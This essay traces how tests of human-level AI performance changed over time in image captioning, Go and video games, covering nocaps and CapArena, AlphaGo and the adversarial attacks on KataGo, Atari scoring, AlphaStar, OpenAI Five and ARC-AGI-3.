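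| Objects in the photograph | Share of photographs | CIDEr, system | CIDEr, people | SPICE, system | SPICE, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 12% | 89.0 | 80.6 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| Both kinds | 70% | 87.8 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| Unfamiliar only | 18% | 80.1 | 91.6 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| All | 100% | 86.6 | 85.3 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The system's overall lead of 1.3 points was only on CIDEr. People scored higher on SPICE in every row of the results table. Even on CIDEr, they led by 11.5 points on photographs with only unfamiliar objects, the hardest part of the benchmark.

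Part of the lead came from a final stage of training, in which the team used reinforcement learning to raise the score itself. On a separate set of nocaps photographs, this stage raised the system's CIDEr score from 85.3 to 88.3, past the human score of 87.1, but its SPICE score only from 12.2 to 12.4. Without it, the system would have scored below people on both metrics.

Hu and colleagues correctly claimed only to have surpassed the human CIDEr score, but Microsoft's *Azure Cognitive Services has achieved human parity in image captioning* (2020) presented the result as parity in captioning itself. A longer Microsoft announcement described the captions as more descriptive and accurate than those people had written for the same images. The evidence was a comparison of automatic scores, with no human judges. Harsh Agrawal, one of the creators of nocaps, cautioned that its metrics only roughly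 match what people prefer, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s image-captioning AI is pretty darn good at describing pictures* (2020).

### Judging captions with a rubric

A year later, another group of researchers asked people to grade captions using a written rubric. Graders scored each caption on precision (how accurate it was) and recall (how much of the important content it covered), and took off points for clumsy or wordy sentences and for language that was not inclusive. They rated human captions substantially higher than machine captions, mainly because the human ones covered more of the important content, but the machine captions scored higher on every automatic metric in the comparison.

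The 2015 judges had compared whole captions. Separate grades show why a machine could write a caption with no mistakes and still do worse than a person. "A man standing in a room" may be accurate even if it leaves out the birthday cake he is holding.

Of the automatic metrics, CLIPScore matched these graders' judgments most closely. It uses a neural network to compare the caption with the picture and needs no reference captions.

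### Detailed captions in 2025 and 2026

COCO's captions average about ten words. Vision-language models, which are language models that also take in images, can write a paragraph about a picture, so a ten-word reference is of little use for judging what they write. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared 14 of these models with people on long descriptions. The human descriptions came from DOCCI, a collection of photographs whose annotators had to describe objects, attributes and actions in detail.

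Researchers first asked annotators to score each description from 1 to 5, but the scores were inconsistent because nearly all the descriptions covered the main content. The researchers switched to showing annotators two anonymous descriptions of the same photograph and asking which was better. Annotators penalised invented objects heavily, and when two descriptions were about equally good, they marked down one that was noticeably too long. Between October 2024 and February 2025, annotators cast 6,522 votes, spending an average of more than two minutes on each. When two annotators judged the same pair, they agreed 78% of the time.

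A statistical model turned the votes into a rating for each competitor, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same as people or slightly higher, while most models with openly available weights scored much lower. GPT-4o's captions often included details that the human writer had missed, such as a poster in a window behind a yacht.

This is much better evidence of parity than a CIDEr score, because people compared the captions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The evidence is still limited because the annotators were graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors, and most of the photographs showed everyday scenes. Models also still made mistakes that few people would make. One mistook a row of tomato slices for painted shields, and another read a clock as 1:53 when it showed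 about 1:07.

Cheng and colleagues also checked how well automatic metrics reproduced the ranking from the votes. A correlation of 1 means the metric puts the models in the same order as the votes, and a negative correlation means better models tend to get worse scores.

| Way of ranking the models | Rank correlation with the votes |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge, with a human reference | 0.943 |
| METEOR | 0.785 |
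| Length of the description | 0.710 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.424 |
| SPICE | 0.275 |
| CIDEr | −0.279 |
| CLIPScore | −0.574 |

SPICE and CLIPScore had each agreed best with human judges in an earlier study of short captions. On long descriptions, SPICE was a poor guide to human judgments and CLIPScore was misleading. METEOR did only slightly better than counting words. A metric that works for one kind of caption needs to be checked against human judges again before it is used for another.

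Using GPT-4o as a judge costs only about $4 per model, but GPT-4o was also one of the competitors. Its average bias for or against particular models was 4.4 percentage points, about half of METEOR's. On individual pairs of captions, it agreed with the human vote 63% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 68% of the time under the same rules for ties.

Tests from 2026 cover newer models but give less information about how those models compare with people. For *ITIScore*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) collected 1.8 million ratings of short and long captions written by ten models, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3. The models scored lowest on conciseness in short captions and on completeness in long ones. The comparison included no human captions, and the scores are relative to each rater's average, so they cannot show whether any model has reached human level.

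*MONET* (2026) did include captions from outside the models, the ones that came with the images. Its annotators compared pairs of captions for 5,000 images and ranked long captions from two models above these original captions. The originals are a weak baseline, since their writers may never have meant to describe the pictures fully.

Many current benchmarks have returned to the two questions of the 2021 rubric, with a language model in place of the graders. *CAPEval* (2026) turns a human caption into a checklist of small facts, and a language model marks each one as correct, wrong or not mentioned, which gives separate scores for coverage and precision. *CycleCap* (2026) uses three other tests of this kind. In one of them, CapsBench, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about an image from the caption alone, so a caption loses points if it leaves out a fact. *VisionPangu* (2026)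 still scored long descriptions of COCO photographs with the older metrics BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE.

Human references are also becoming less independent of the models. For the benchmark in *GPIC* (2026), annotators correct a machine's draft. This probably makes the references more complete, just as checking labels against model answers improved ImageNet, but they no longer show what a person would write alone.

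### Which changes of test were justified

The use of human judges in 2015 meets all four conditions for a justified change of criterion. Chen and colleagues had already written that automatic metrics do not always match human judgement and that they hoped to add human evaluations. The judges assessed human captions in the same way as the entries, and the scores of the human captions served as the pass mark. The objection that machines had already won on BLEU was weak, because BLEU can wrongly score a caption about a giraffe above one about a child on a tennis court.

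SPICE was a justified improvement to the automatic metrics, though a small one for scoring single captions. It gave researchers a cheaper substitute for human judges but did not change what counted as success.

nocaps had a good reason to change the photographs, because systems that could not recognise a dolphin were plainly not ready for pictures in general. But it created a new milestone, captioning unfamiliar objects, and could not cancel results on familiar ones. It also gave people a list of objects that the systems did not get. Its main fault was that it kept CIDEr as a headline measure three years after the COCO contest had shown that CIDEr underrates people. Microsoft met the published criterion in 2020, so a forecaster who had predicted a CIDEr score above the human one on nocaps by that year was right. A forecaster who had predicted captions as good as a person's was not, since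 the only support was a metric with a known bias in the machines' favour.

The move to long descriptions did not keep machines from passing the test. Of the changes to the test, it looks most like moving the goalposts, because no judges had yet found machines equal to people on short captions under the 2021 rubric. But GPT-4o matched people the first time Cheng and colleagues ran the new test, so the best date for human-level captioning of everyday photographs is the winter of 2024–25, if "human-level" means matching careful annotators on long captions. The leading models of December 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o and are very likely past that level.

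Xu and colleagues left people out of their comparison, which is reasonable for choosing between models. But a claim of human-level performance requires people to take the same test, so their comparison cannot show whether models have reached human level in captioning harder material, such as medical images or works of art. To test that, specialists would need to caption the same images, and other specialists would need to judge the captions without knowing which were written by people.

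## Go: how large the jump was and who had expected it

Progress in Go is easier to judge than progress in captioning because every game has a winner. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but people still disagree about how far ahead of the trend the win was, why it was ahead, and whether experts should have expected it.

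### Elo ratings

An Elo rating sums up a player's results in one number. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player with a 230-point rating lead has a 79% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead raises that to 91%. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one dan, or one step in amateur rank, on the online Go server KGS.

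They set their scale so that Fan Hui, the European champion, had 2,908 points, which put Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs, at 1,929. The programs' ratings relative to one another are based on many games, but the link to human ratings is based on ten games between AlphaGo and Fan Hui. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five faster informal ones.

### Why Go resisted the methods that won at chess

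A chess program examines its legal moves, the possible replies, and so on to some depth. It then scores the resulting positions and works backwards to find the move that scores best against the opponent's strongest replies. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives around 10¹²³ possible games. In Go the figures are about 250 and 150, which gives around 10³⁶⁰.

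No computer can search chess or Go in full, so chess programs stop early and score the position. Counting the pieces on each side gives a good first estimate in chess. In Go every stone is alike, and whether a group of stones will survive may depend on a fight at the other end of the board. Programmers never found a formula that scored Go positions well enough.

Monte Carlo tree search, which the programmer Rémi Coulom helped introduce in 2006, evaluates a position without a formula by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting how often each side wins. It plays more of these simulated games from the moves that have done well so far. This method brought programs to the level of strong amateurs, but in 2014 they still needed a four-stone handicap, or about four free moves at the start, against professionals.

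### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it on 160,000 games between strong amateurs, and it correctly predicted the player's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. A copy then played against older versions of itself and learned from wins and losses.

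The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on whole human games, it memorised the games' outcomes, because successive positions in one game are nearly identical. The team therefore had the policy network play more than 30 million games against itself and took one position from each game.

During a game, the search combined the networks:

1. From the current position, the program followed the moves with the highest Q + u. Q is a move's average result so far. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Promising moves get early attention, and the bonus shrinks as the program tries them.
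2. At the end of the line, it scored the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.
3. It used this score to update Q for every move on the line, and started again.
4. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It beat Crazy Stone 77% of the time even after giving it a four-stone head start.

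### Brundage's adjustments for hardware, data and effort

The day before the match with Lee Sedol, the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, asked how much of AlphaGo's advance came from better methods. He argued that a fair comparison has to allow for computing power, training data and team size. The effect of computing power can be checked against Silver and colleagues' own ratings.

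| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 | – |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 809 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 1,239 |

Brundage pointed out that the version of AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. The largest version used far more hardware than any earlier Go program, so its lead over Crazy Stone reflects both a better method and more hardware.

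But the one-GPU version is a poor basis for this argument. A second GPU added 557 points, more than the next 278 GPUs and 1,872 CPUs combined, probably because the one-GPU version had to run both networks on the same chip. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already three and a half dan ahead of Crazy Stone on hardware a hobbyist could nearly afford. Facebook's program darkfmcts3, which also used neural networks, ran on as many as 64 GPUs and had reached only 5 dan on KGS, one rank below Crazy Stone.

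Brundage suggested running an older program on a comparable cluster. Nobody seems to have done so, but a rough estimate is possible. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn reported a figure from the programmers of MoGo, an earlier tree-search program. With twice the computation, MoGo beat its former self 63% of the time, a gain of 92 Elo points. At that rate, going from 32 CPUs to 1,920, or 5.9 doublings, would raise Crazy Stone's rating by about 545 points and leave it some 690 behind the largest AlphaGo. Hearn thought it optimistic to assume that gains against a program's former self carry over to other opponents, so hardware may explain even less of the lead. The estimate also ignores AlphaGo's 280 GPUs, but Crazy Stone couldn't use GPUs, and the ability to use them was part of AlphaGo's advance.

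Adjusting for data is harder. Brundage did not know what earlier programs had trained on, and wrote that a version trained only by playing itself would be more impressive. To compare effort, he estimated that DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, including experts in computer Go, and Facebook's had one or two. He thought people should be slightly less impressed by the result because a large, expert team ought to make faster progress. He still called it an impressive achievement and gave AlphaGo a very good chance against Lee Sedol.

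### The jump in years

AI Impacts did not include Go in its case studies of jumps, but its measure is easy to apply to Go. The measure is the lead over the old trend divided by the trend's yearly rate. *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a blog post by an amateur player, lists the program Zen's KGS rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. By the time of Silver and colleagues' paper, Zen and Crazy Stone had both reached 6 dan. The yearly rate was therefore 1.33 dan up to 2012, 0.33 after that, and 0.83 overall.

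| AlphaGo version | Lead in dan | Years at the 2009–12 rate | Years at the 2009–15 rate | Years at the 2012–15 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Two GPUs | 3.5 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 10.6 |
| Largest version | 5.4 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Largest version, with Crazy Stone on as many CPUs | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 9.0 |

The size of the jump depends at least as much on the choice of trend as on the adjustment for hardware. Measured against the trend over the whole six years, AlphaGo was a jump of about four to six years' progress, below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The jump exceeds ten years only if the baseline is the slow period after 2012, which was already ending. The program darkfmcts3 had gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly by adding neural networks.

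The jump also came after decades of progress. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating the top-ranked player in 2017.

### Coulom, Bowling and Yamashita

Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought a computer's win over a professional was at least a decade away, citing works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. Anyone who said "at least a decade" in 2000 or 2002 was right, so only the 2014 work is evidence that the win surprised experts.

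That work is a Wired article by Alan Levinovitz. In the passage reproduced in the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014), Levinovitz asks Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, when a machine will win without a handicap. Coulom answers, "I think maybe ten years", and adds that he does not like to make predictions. Big Think summarised the article as "Experts predict" that human dominance would last at least 10 more years, which presented one programmer's reluctant guess as a minimum that experts agreed on.

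Other people gave quite different answers.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | 2007 | About ten years | 2017 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Four years to superhuman play | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Maybe ten years | 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, poker AI researcher | 2015 | At most five years to superhuman play | By 2020 |

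Measured against AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in October 2015, Coulom's prediction was off by more than eight years. Bowling's was right, but it gave only a maximum of five years, which is easier to get right than a specific date. Yamashita extrapolated the trend in programs' strength, and Brundage judged that prediction to be one year off.

Yamashita's prediction came close partly by luck. At Zen's pace up to 2012, the best programs would have reached about 9 dan by 2015, but those other than AlphaGo had reached only 6 dan. AlphaGo's new method made up the difference just in time. Hsu also came close on the date, but he expected Monte Carlo methods to play no significant part in beating the best players, and AlphaGo relied on them.

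Brundage took Yamashita's result as support for extrapolation over intuition, but in Hearn's case intuition was much closer to the truth. Hearn calculated that a program would gain one stone every four years if each doubling of computation was worth half a stone and computing power doubled every two years. MoGo had just beaten a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and the professional thought that eight stones would be hard. That left eight stones to make up, which would take 32 years, though Hearn remarked that ten years seemed intuitively reasonable. The calculation assumed that the search method would stay the same.

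A writer who picks one forecaster after the event can therefore support almost any story. Suppose 20 experts each name a different number of years from 1 to 20, and the event happens after two. A writer could quote the expert who said 20 to show that everyone was amazed, or the one who said 2 to show that the event was predictable. In either case, readers wouldn't learn that the median was ten and a half. Brundage criticised the ten-year claim as cherry-picked, but he himself reported Bowling's answer, which came from a conversation, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go, so nobody can say what experts as a group expected.

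Several people recognized that the timing depended on effort. At a meeting of game-AI specialists about a year before the win, participants generally agreed that a concerted push by Google or another company could speed up progress. One commenter on the 2014 blog post guessed ten years but warned that small budgets for Go research made this hard to predict. There was also an early technical warning in late 2014, when a network by Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86% of games without searching, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. GNU Go was a weak program, but Coulom had given his estimate before this result.

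### A break in the trend or a larger investment?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, took AlphaGo as evidence that AI can improve in sudden leaps, which matters to him because a leap at a more general level of ability would leave little time to react. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* gives his best argument. AlphaGo contained very little that was new, since neural networks, tree search and the chips all existed already, yet it played far above the trend. Many earlier technologies led up to it, but "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability", so gradual progress in the parts of a system doesn't guarantee gradual progress in what the system can do.

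Those who disagree attribute the leap to a sudden rise in spending. Before DeepMind, hobbyists and small teams worked on computer Go. A rich company then gave it a large team and a lot of hardware, and the results improved with the investment. They argue that such a rise is less likely in work that is worth a lot of money, because many companies will already be competing to do it. They therefore think AlphaGo is little evidence of how the technologies that matter most will progress.

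Yudkowsky's point still holds after adjusting for hardware, since about three dan of the lead remain. But the investment argument explains why the leap happened in Go and at that time. Brundage noticed that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and reasoned that a team starting 10 or 20 years later might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. If so, the size of a jump depends partly on how long a problem has been neglected. The same reasoning implies that a large jump could happen in some more general ability if only one or two companies were seriously pursuing it.

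Issawiki asks whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind, and how good its second-best design was. Silver and colleagues' tests of incomplete versions of AlphaGo partly answer this. Without its value network, AlphaGo was rated 2,416, about two dan above Crazy Stone, and the value network added another two dan. Without the policy network, its rating fell to 2,077. AlphaGo's full lead therefore came from at least two sizeable improvements, and the public record would have looked smoother if DeepMind had published them one at a time.

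Even a clear jump in Go would be only one case. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a similar argument about AlphaZero, a successor that learned several games, and answers that a single jump among many areas of AI barely raises the chance of a jump in any other particular area. That seems right. AlphaGo shows that a leap of several years can happen when a well-funded team takes up a neglected problem, but it doesn't show how often this will happen.

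### Learning without human games

After 2016 people began to ask for more than a win, such as a program that learned without human examples. Brundage had called for this before the Lee Sedol match, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said that the company would try it, so the criterion was not made up afterwards to belittle the result. DeepMind met it in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. As Grace notes, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Human games had helped AlphaGo, but superhuman play did not require them.

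KataGo, the strongest program whose code is public, also learns from self-play. Since December 2022, however, its developer has started at most a few tenths of a percent of those games from positions that people picked to correct known weaknesses.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had chosen this handicap, worth about 18 points, because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as quoted by Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, thought KataGo had played less aggressively than it could, because the organisers had turned down some of its settings for handicap games. Morse also said that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of casual games against professionals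 who get two stones. The true gap is therefore probably more than two stones. In 2014 professionals gave programs a four-stone handicap.

### Learning from as many games as a person plays

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues included a harder milestone, beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. A professional who played ten games a day for 15 years would have played about 55,000. AlphaGo trained on 160,000 human games, played 1.3 million to improve its policy network and then generated over 30 million for its value network, more than 500 times the professional's total.

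No well-known program has met this milestone. Developers would have to limit a program's games on purpose, and they have no practical reason to, because a program can so easily play against itself. It is also unclear from the wording whether imagined games count, such as the thousands AlphaGo played out while choosing a single move. People imagine continuations too, though far fewer. A fair test would need rules for this, and for whether a program may start with knowledge from other games or from books about Go, as a person can.

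### Programs that beat superhuman programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a program far stronger than any human could still lose to a bad player with the right trick. The researchers trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The opponent lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

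The adversary beats a strong opponent even though its general play is poor. An Elo rating can't describe this, because it assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent is strong.

KataGo's developer responded by training it on ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. The third column gives the number of simulations KataGo ran for each move. KataGo needs only about 64 to be superhuman.

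| KataGo version | Attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture.

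Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. In one, a KataGo network and an adversary took turns training to beat each other for nine rounds. A new adversary, with less than 5% as much training as the defended network, then won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images, but ring attacks beat that too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

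These defeats justify a separate milestone but don't undo the 2016 one, which was about beating the best players in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues ask that nobody be able to lure a program into a losing blunder that a human would not make, which holds people and machines to the same standard. The test is demanding in one respect, because the adversary practises against a copy of the program that cannot learn from its losses, while a person would soon stop falling for the trick.

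Morse said in 2026 that the best-known attacks no longer work on KataGo and that Shin used none of them in the match. Morse also believes that KataGo has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring. This is an experienced player's opinion, and Tseng and colleagues' measurements stop in May 2024. Each earlier defence stopped the attacks it had trained on but failed against a new adversary, so the lack of a known working attack is weak evidence that KataGo is now safe.

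## How the tests for video games changed

Unlike a Go result, which concerns a single game, Atari results cover dozens of games, each with its own scoring scale. Anyone who says that a program beats people at Atari has to choose how to combine the scores and which person to compare the program with. Researchers have changed both choices several times since 2015. The real-time games StarCraft II and Dota 2 brought further disputes about how fast a program may act and how much it may see.

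### The human-normalised score

Researchers usually put different games on one scale with the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100% × (program's score − random score) ÷ (human's score − random score).

Random play gets 0% and the reference human gets 100%. The table gives invented scores for five games.

| Game | Random play | Human | Program | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
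| A | 10 | 60 | 1,010 | 2,000% |
| B | 100 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 120% |
| C | 200 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 80% |
| D | 50 | 450 | 250 | 50% |
| E | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 0% |

The program's mean score is 450% but its median is 80%, and it beats the person in only two of the five games. Game A accounts for almost all of the mean. If the program scored 2,010 points there, the mean would rise to 850% with no improvement anywhere else.

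The median is harder to inflate, but it doesn't reflect the worst games. Raising game C to 110% would raise the median to 110%, even though the program still could not score a point in game E. For a set of ten newer games, *VISTA* (2026) reports a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a zero in any game makes the average zero.

### The reference human on Atari

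The 100% mark on Atari comes from one professional games tester, whose scores DeepMind published in its 2015 *Nature* paper. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes, with the sound off. DeepMind's program had about 38 days of playing time on each game.

After two hours of practice, the tester was a competent beginner. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the world records for 58 games on the same scale and found a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading program from 2017, had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%, so at a typical game it was far better than the tester but far worse than the record holders.

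### From half of the games to all of them

DeepMind's 2015 claim about more than half of the games relied on a threshold of 75% of the human tester's score. FastML pointed out that with a threshold of 100%, the program fell short in more than half of them. Respondents to the 2016 survey of researchers were told that the program beat the tester in 47% of games, according to the wording AI Impacts published.

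Researchers then turned to average scores. By March 2016, Brundage put the best median score well above 100% of human performance and the mean at around 600%. He thought programs had been close to human level for only a short time, around 2014 and 2015.

Programs that learn from rewards still failed at a few games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and jump over a skull to fetch a key before earning any points, so a program may never come across its first reward.

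In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) objected that earlier programs got good averages by doing extremely well in many games, despite doing very badly in the hardest ones. Their program was the first to beat the standard human score in all 57 games. Its network represents a range of strategies, from ones that mainly explore to ones that only collect known rewards, and the program learns which to favour at each stage of training. Judging programs on every game instead of on their average was a justified change, because the benchmark had always been meant to test general competence.

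Agent57 needed a great deal of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored 3,094 points in the game Alien after 1 billion frames, or screen images, and 252,890 after 90 billion. At 60 frames a second, those are about six months and 47 years of continuous play. A newer program, MEME, scored 41,049 after only 200 million frames, or 39 days.

### World records, added randomness and equal practice

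Even after a program had beaten the tester in every game, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that programs were still far from superhuman and proposed world records as the baseline. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts the games in which a program matches or beats the record, and its own program did so in 22 of 57.

World records are a sensible standard for calling a program "superhuman", but the comparison is uneven. A record is someone's best game ever, sometimes one that lasted many hours, while a program's score is an average over many games, each stopped after half an hour in the usual test.

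Another change dealt with memorisation. In the software that imitates the Atari console, the same button presses from the same start always give the same result, so a program could learn a long sequence of presses and ignore the screen. In 2017 the benchmark's maintainers recommended that, a quarter of the time, the software repeat the previous press instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised run of 20 presses, each different from the last, then has a 0.75²⁰ chance, or about 1 in 300, of going through unaltered.

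From 2019 researchers also tested how quickly programs learn. They limited each program to 100,000 actions of four frames each, or just under two hours of play, which is about as much practice as the human tester had. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero reached a mean score of about 190% and a median slightly above 100% under this limit. The test uses only 26 games and leaves out Montezuma's Revenge. The program and the tester get about equal practice on each game, but the tester already has years of experience with ladders, keys and doors.

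### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in several places at once on a map they can only partly see. The survey's milestone required a program to beat the best players at least half the time "given a video of the screen". DeepMind's program AlphaStar instead received a list of the visible units with their positions and health, which is easier to use than video.

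In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. All ten games took place on one map, with both sides playing Protoss, one of the game's three races. TLO normally played a different race.

AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute and the professional player MaNa about 390, which seemed to show that speed did not decide the matches. Critics replied that AlphaStar acted much faster in short bursts. DeepMind's limits allowed 50 actions in any five seconds, and AlphaStar saved its fastest play for battles, where it moved damaged units out of danger with a precision no person could match. A professional's count also includes many redundant clicks, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

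The other complaint was that AlphaStar could see and command units anywhere in the visible parts of the map, while a person has to move the camera from one fight to the next. A version that had to move a camera played MaNa live that January and lost. The loss is weak evidence that the unrestricted view decided the earlier result, since it was a single game, the new version had trained for less time, and MaNa found a raid that the program repeatedly failed to handle well.

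DeepMind changed most of the disputed conditions for its *Nature* paper that October. AlphaStar now used a camera view, could make at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, and played all three races on the maps used in ordinary competitive play. It ranked above 99.8% of players on the official European ladder, though it was still rated below the best professionals. The restrictions therefore affected how it compared with champions more than whether it could play well.

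### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, read the state of the game directly from the software and reacted in about a fifth of a second, a delay OpenAI had lengthened to bring it closer to a person's.

The main disputes were about couriers and heroes. Couriers carry items to players. A team normally had one, and opponents could kill it. In an exhibition in August 2018, every player had an invulnerable courier. Critics said the steady supply of healing items suited the program's aggressive style. The program won the first two games against former professionals and commentators, then lost the third, for which the audience had picked the program's heroes.

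Later that month OpenAI Five lost both its games against professional teams at the game's world championship. It played with the normal courier but also faced stronger opponents and used heroes that someone else had chosen, so the losses do not show which restriction had mattered most.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and could not use items that create extra units to control. The 17 heroes allow 6,188 possible teams of five, compared with about 168 million from the full list. Professionals prepare combinations from the whole list, so the limit kept them from using much of what they knew. This was the critics' best objection, and OpenAI ended the project without a match under full rules, so the results show superhuman play only in a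 restricted version of Dota 2.

### Angry Birds

Angry Birds looks much simpler. The player fires birds from a catapult at towers of blocks. A 2016 survey asked researchers when a program would play new levels better than the best human players, and they expected this to be one of the earliest milestones that AI would reach.

That has been the goal of an annual competition since 2012. Programs get screenshots and half an hour to play a set of levels they have never seen, and the best of them then face people. People kept winning those matches in the years after the survey, and no program is known to have beaten the best players. The game is hard partly because a slight change in the angle of a shot can bring a tower down in a completely different way. Memorising good shots doesn't help either, because the levels are new.

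Much less effort went into the Angry Birds competition than into AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. Most entrants were university groups, such as the Czech Technical University's team, which won in 2014 and 2015, and the University of Bamberg's, which won in 2016 with a program that students had helped to build. Each AlphaStar program practised for up to 200 years of game time, and OpenAI Five for about 45,000 years. The competition is good evidence that small teams found Angry Birds hard, but it shows little about what a leading laboratory could have done, because none made a comparable attempt.

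### General models and Pokémon

All of these programs trained on the game they played. By 2025 people were testing general language models on games the models had not trained on. In May of that year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a long adventure game in which nothing happens until the player acts.

An outside developer had written software that read the map from the game's memory, turned it into text and provided tools for finding routes. Even with this help, the first complete run took about 800 hours, while a person needs a few dozen hours. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed.

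Finishing a Pokémon game shows that a model can pursue a goal over thousands of moves. It is weaker evidence that the model can learn a new game, because models train on text from the web, which includes many Pokémon guides.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI competitions, built a test of 135 unfamiliar puzzle games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The games appear on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and change only when the player moves. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

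For each level a program completes, its score is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions it took and h is the human baseline. If people need 10 actions and the program takes 100, it gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but a game met that standard if just two of its ten testers finished it. The baseline is stricter than "typical human" suggests, because it is roughly the median of only the people who completed the level.

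Suppose four of ten people finish a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is the third-best result, 40. With credit capped at 115%, the four score 115%, 115%, 100% and 44%, and the other six score nothing. The ten average 37%, so a program that scores 100% on this level does much better than the average tester.

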